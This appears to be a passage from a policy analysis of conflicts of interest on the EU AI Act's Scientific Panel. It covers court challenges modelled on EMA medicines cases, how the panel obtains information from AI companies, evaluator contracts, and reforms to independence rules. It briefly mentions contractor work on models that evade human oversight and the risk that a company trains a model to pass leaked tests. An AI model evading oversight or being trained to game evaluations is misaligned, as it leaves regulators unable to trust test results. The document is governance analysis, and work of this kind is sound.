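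This reasoning supports the Commission's apparent view that a university's own chatbot does not disqualify its professors from the panel. The support is indirect, because the EMA's policy expressly exempts universities and the panel's rule does not. By the same logic, a professor who works in a laboratory the university runs jointly with an AI company would be in a weaker position than a colleague in another department.

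One of the two experts in the Aplidin case had also declared work on rival medicines. The Court did not examine that issue in 2023 and sent the case back to the General Court. After the Hopveus judgment, the European Commission reassessed how the EMA had chosen its experts. The Pharma Letter's *Aplidin to be re-evaluated by the EMA* (2024) reports that the Commission then revoked its refusal of Aplidin because an expert involved in developing a rival product had taken part. The General Court closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to European Biotechnology's *EC ordered to pay cost of PharmaMar vs EMA case*.

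The Commission gave up a six-year-old decision over one expert's tie to a competitor, without waiting for the court to rule. This supports ICCL's warning better than the Hopveus judgment that ICCL cites.

### Challenging a decision that began with an alert

Suppose the panel issues an alert about an OpenAI model after 33 members vote for it. One of the 33 took part in the discussion and works for an evaluator that receives much of its income from Anthropic. The Commission investigates and orders OpenAI to restrict the model.

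OpenAI would challenge the Commission's decision, since the alert itself does not bind anyone. In that challenge, it could still contest what happened in the panel. In the Hopveus case, the courts could not hear the action against the EMA, but they examined the EMA's procedure because the Commission had relied on the agency's opinion.

After *D & A Pharma*, the Commission would have a weak defence if it argued that the alert would have passed with 32 votes, because the objection also concerns the member's influence on the discussion. A better argument is that a single member matters less in a panel of 60 than in the group that discussed Aplidin, which had 13 people, including two patient representatives. The Court wrote that each member may have considerable influence "in some circumstances", which allows a distinction between someone who drafted an alert and someone who attended one meeting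 and voted.

The panel's purely advisory role, which the Commission would also point out, is not a sufficient defence by itself. The experts on Hopveus also only advised, and they were further from the decision because they advised a committee, whose opinion went to the Commission.

This argument is more persuasive when it focuses on the basis for the decision. The Commission attached the EMA's scientific conclusions to its refusal to authorise Aplidin, whereas after an alert, the AI Office can demand documents, have the model tested and hear the company's answers. If the final decision depended on that evidence, and the Commission could have started the case without an alert, a court might well conclude that the alert had no decisive influence. But if an understaffed AI Office copied the panel's reasoning into the decision, the case would look much more like the medicines cases.

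The panel may stay involved after the alert. When the AI Office decides to take measures, the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on them. A conflict of interest among these three would be more dangerous for the Commission than one among the 60 voters, because the three advise on the measures that the company would challenge.

How a court would weigh this is uncertain, since the medicines cases concerned a different procedure and a more detailed conflicts policy. But companies have strong reason to challenge decisions on grounds of impartiality. Constantin reports that lawyers already dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen during testing. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore easily end up in court anyway, and adding a complaint about impartiality would take little extra work because the company's lawyers can read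 all 60 declarations of interests.

A successful challenge would take time. The Commission refused Hopveus in July 2020, and the Court annulled the refusal in March 2024. An order restricting an AI model would normally stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. After more than three years, few people would still be using the model, but the company might recover a large fine.

The outcome of a complaint would be harder to predict if it concerned a member's opinions rather than a commercial tie. OpenAI could argue that Bengio's public call for safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies raised a legitimate doubt about his impartiality. *D & A Pharma* gives little guidance on whether a court would agree, because the experts in that case had links to drug companies.

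Litigation also protects companies better than it protects the public. A company that benefits from a friendly panel member has no reason to sue, and other private parties can usually challenge an EU decision only if it concerns them directly and individually. If a member with ties to Anthropic talked colleagues out of an alert, there might be no decision to challenge. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the Commission a stronger reason to exclude a company's rivals and critics than to exclude members who favour the company. Keeping those members off a task depends mostly on the Secretariat.

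## Getting company knowledge without company employees on the panel

The Scientific Panel can get most of what it needs from AI companies without giving their employees seats. The Commission can compel providers to hand over documents, and since August 2026 it can demand the same depth of access to a model that the provider's own staff have. It is harder to find people with the experience to know which documents to ask for. Some former employees and outside testers have that experience, and the AI Office has hired a few of them.

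### What a serving employee could add

If the Commission could appoint a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, the researcher would have to keep Anthropic's secrets, so the rest of the panel would learn little about its unreleased models beyond what Anthropic agreed to share. The researcher would also have to stay out of questions about Anthropic because of the job, and about OpenAI because the two companies compete, and so would have missed the panel's first known enforcement work.

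The researcher could still offer general know-how, such as what records a frontier company keeps of a failed training run, or how an answer to a regulator can sound complete while leaving out the important part. Unlike a former employee's knowledge, this knowledge would stay current for as long as the researcher kept the job. It is the main thing the panel loses by excluding employees, though other channels can replace part of it.

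### Public hearings

Panel members can question company staff at a hearing. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, at least three members must request one, and the Chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it, but neither has to agree. The panel can use hearings to gather evidence for any of its tasks, including alerts, and the public can see who took part and what the panel concluded.

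The regulation calls these hearings "thematic", and they suit general questions best. If the panel were considering a new benchmark for cyberattacks, engineers from several companies could explain how a model might score well without being dangerous, and academics could challenge them at the same hearing.

Hearings are a poor way to learn companies' secrets. Attendance is voluntary, and an engineer will not describe a weakness in the company's security while competitors are listening. A hearing about one model would also warn its provider that an alert might be coming. When all the companies want the same thing, such as a higher threshold for systemic risk, they have no reason to correct each other. The Commission mentioned no plans for a hearing in its account of the panel's November meeting.

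### Requests for information

To get confidential facts, the panel can ask the Commission to send a provider a formal request. A third of the members must first agree. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task, and that the request covers only the material and detail the task needs.

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request. It weighs the need to protect trade secrets, but a trade secret does not automatically block a request. The Office must give reasons for a refusal. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, whose time to answer is added to the two weeks.

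The rapporteur must then promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still withhold the material if it foresees a security risk. The rapporteur and contributors have access for a limited time, which they can ask to extend.

The requirement to be precise is a problem for outsiders. A rapporteur who suspects that a company ignored a bad test result cannot easily ask for "all test results", because that is probably too broad, and cannot name the relevant report without knowing that it exists. The rapporteur could first ask for a list of the tests the company ran in a given period and then for particular reports, but with two requests, the AI Office's decisions alone could take four weeks. A former employee might know which reports to ask for without needing the list.

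Members who start an alert on their own initiative face another obstacle. Only a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat can submit a request, and these members may not have one. They would apparently need the Secretariat to appoint one first, so the panel has the least access to company documents when it acts most independently of the AI Office.

The AI Office also sends its own requests to providers. The news site Forkast reports that more than 30 providers have received them, with one set of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. The panel has no automatic right to read the replies.

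### Evaluations with an employee's level of access

A company's documents about its model may not match what the model does. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if it lacks enough information to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

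Under its 2026 rules on evaluations, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission can also order the provider to turn off logs of what the evaluators do. Those logs could reveal the tests to the company, which could then train its next model to pass them.

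The provider may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment over an objection only if the provider's evidence proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. METR's voluntary work at Anthropic had weaker protection, because Anthropic could drop part of the study midway.

In other respects, voluntary access can go further than the Commission's legal powers. The rules list technical forms of access and do not mention staff interviews, whereas METR held about fifteen at Anthropic. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands access, but the company would presumably choose who speaks. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also do not cover models still in development. METR has studied companies' best internal models with the companies' permission, but the Commission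 might have to fight in court to do the same.

Finding evaluators may be difficult too. The Commission can choose them from a standing list, appoint panel members directly or buy the work through public procurement. When assessing a candidate's independence, it must consider any earlier evaluations the candidate did for the Commission. This is a sensible precaution against evaluators who want to please the regulator, but it could count against the few people with the most experience.

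### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply from Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the evaluation unit in late July, perhaps because the two counts include different posts.

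Hiring is the most direct way to get an insider's know-how. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists Simon Möller, formerly of Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, among the safety unit's early recruits. Someone who leaves Google for the AI Office works full time for the regulator and no longer depends on Google for a salary. But recruitment was slow, and when the Office had about 125 staff, it still had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

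The Office also buys help from contractors. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the value of the Office's main tender at €9 million, split into six lots. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors for the first five lots are to model risks, build tests, carry out red teaming on demand and brief the Office on new developments. The sixth lot covers software and methods for testing AI agents. The table lists the contractors that have announced their role.

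| Lot | Subject | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Not known |
| 3 | Loss of control | Not known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not known |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, plus academics from Leiden and Oxford |
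| 6 | Testing AI agents | Not known |

The details for lot 1 come from *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), and those for lot 5 from Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). METR may be working on lot 3. The Irish Times named it as one of the Commission's outside specialists on models that evade human oversight.

The new tests will be private to the Commission, so companies cannot train on them unless somebody leaks them. But contractors will know the tests, and some contractors, such as FAR.AI, also work with the companies. If the panel reviews the tests from lot 1, Adam Gleave, a panel member who co-founded FAR.AI, should recuse himself.

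The budget is small. Six equal lots would each get €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. If a skilled evaluator costs €200,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for two and a half people per lot. METR had about that many people at just one company, Anthropic, for eleven weeks.

### Reports from insiders

The Commission also has a confidential tool through which people who work with AI providers can report violations, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

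Information requests are difficult when the AI Office does not know that a particular document exists, and an insider can report that it does. An insider's report is also current, and the company has not approved it. But it may come from one person who saw only part of what happened or who has a grudge, so the Office has to check it. The implementing regulation gives the panel no right to see these reports.

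### The Advisory Forum

Company employees can sit on the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese predictive analytics company, represents commercial ones. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

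The forum is a good source of knowledge about how the rules work in practice. A firm like Starkdata can explain what it needs from the developer of a model it builds on. But it has no inside knowledge of how OpenAI contains an unreleased model, and a member that had such knowledge would be unlikely to share it with 173 others.

ICCL's suggested fallback of moving experts with conflicts to the forum would work for someone who mainly contributes a point of view. A Google researcher could argue there that a proposed test was impractical, and everyone would know who paid the researcher's salary. But the forum does not issue alerts and cannot start an information request. An expert in biological weapons who was moved there because of a Google grant could no longer do most of the work the Commission needed them for. It would be better for the panel to hear such people as expert witnesses, as the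 EMA does.

### Making more experts independent

The Commission proposes to pay for more evaluators. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which the Commission expects to be operational in 2027. Civil society groups ask for something similar in the open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their use of computing power and their test results.

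Neither proposal needs a change in the law, but both need money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Going from about 40 staff to 160, again assuming €200,000 a person, would cost an extra €24 million a year, a modest sum for the EU budget. Finding 120 more people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying them, and some would come from the same nonprofits that the Commission wants to strengthen.

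Public money also helps only if it replaces company money. The planned EU capacity is meant to support the AI Office and to help providers comply with the Act. If providers became its paying customers, it would have the same reason to keep them happy as a commercial evaluator. SecureBio is a more encouraging example. Its work on lot 1 is its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the United States (SecureBio, 2026). An evaluator with several public clients is harmed less by losing access to one company.

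Guaranteed access to models would help evaluators as much as funding would. The law now guarantees it only for evaluations on the Commission's behalf. The code of practice calls for providers to use qualified independent evaluators, but a provider can usually choose which ones. Giving every qualified evaluator a right to test models would require amending the AI Act, and companies would object, with some justification, that each additional group with access to model weights makes theft easier. Under existing law, the Commission could get part of the benefit by putting many people on its standing list and varying whom it appoints, so that more experts work with new models without needing a company's invitation.

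### Tightening the independence rule

Most of the possible changes to the independence rule need no new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

| Change | Main cost | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before joining the panel | Loss of recent inside knowledge | New criterion in the next call |
| Waiting period after leaving | Fewer applicants, especially early in their careers | Amendment to the implementing regulation, at least |
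| Disclosure of funding amounts and employers' contracts | Paperwork; conflicts with confidentiality clauses | New declaration form with the next call |
| Published recusals | Could reveal an investigation too early | None |

No one prominent in the debate about the panel has argued for a waiting period between leaving a company and joining, although Bak-Coleman's criticism that an evaluation standard ignores recent jobs could support one. The closest existing rule requires the Commission to consider at least the past 12 months of an evaluator's contracts. A 12-month ban for panel members would exclude people when they know most. It would be better to admit them and keep them off questions about their former employer and its direct rivals for the first year, which the Commission can already do when it assigns tasks.

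A waiting period after the term is harder to justify, because a year's ban on working for any AI provider would be a lot to ask for a part-time role. It would fall most heavily on the younger researchers whom Zenner wanted on the panel. A duty to tell the Commission about a new job with a provider, like the one that already applies to companies' outside advisers, would burden members much less and still let officials review the member's past work.

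Disclosing amounts, which Tech Policy Press found missing at the UN's AI panel, would do more good with fewer drawbacks. Members could report money in broad bands and state what share of their employer's income comes from each AI company. Transluce publishes percentages, which shows that this is practical for a small evaluator. For a university, the form should cover only the member's own research group, because almost any grant would look trivial as a share of the whole university's income.

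Some evaluators' contracts may forbid them to reveal what a company pays them. The Commission could make disclosure a condition of future appointments, which would give evaluators a reason to negotiate different terms. In the meantime, the Secretariat already has grounds to ask a member for the figures for internal use before assigning a task, because it has a duty to identify conflicts.

Publishing recusals would follow the practice in EU medicines regulation, and the Secretariat could start at the panel's next meeting. The Commission may hesitate because a company could use the list in court if a member with a known tie was missing from it. But the company's lawyers can already read the member's declaration, and without a published recusal the Commission would find it harder to show that the member did not take part.
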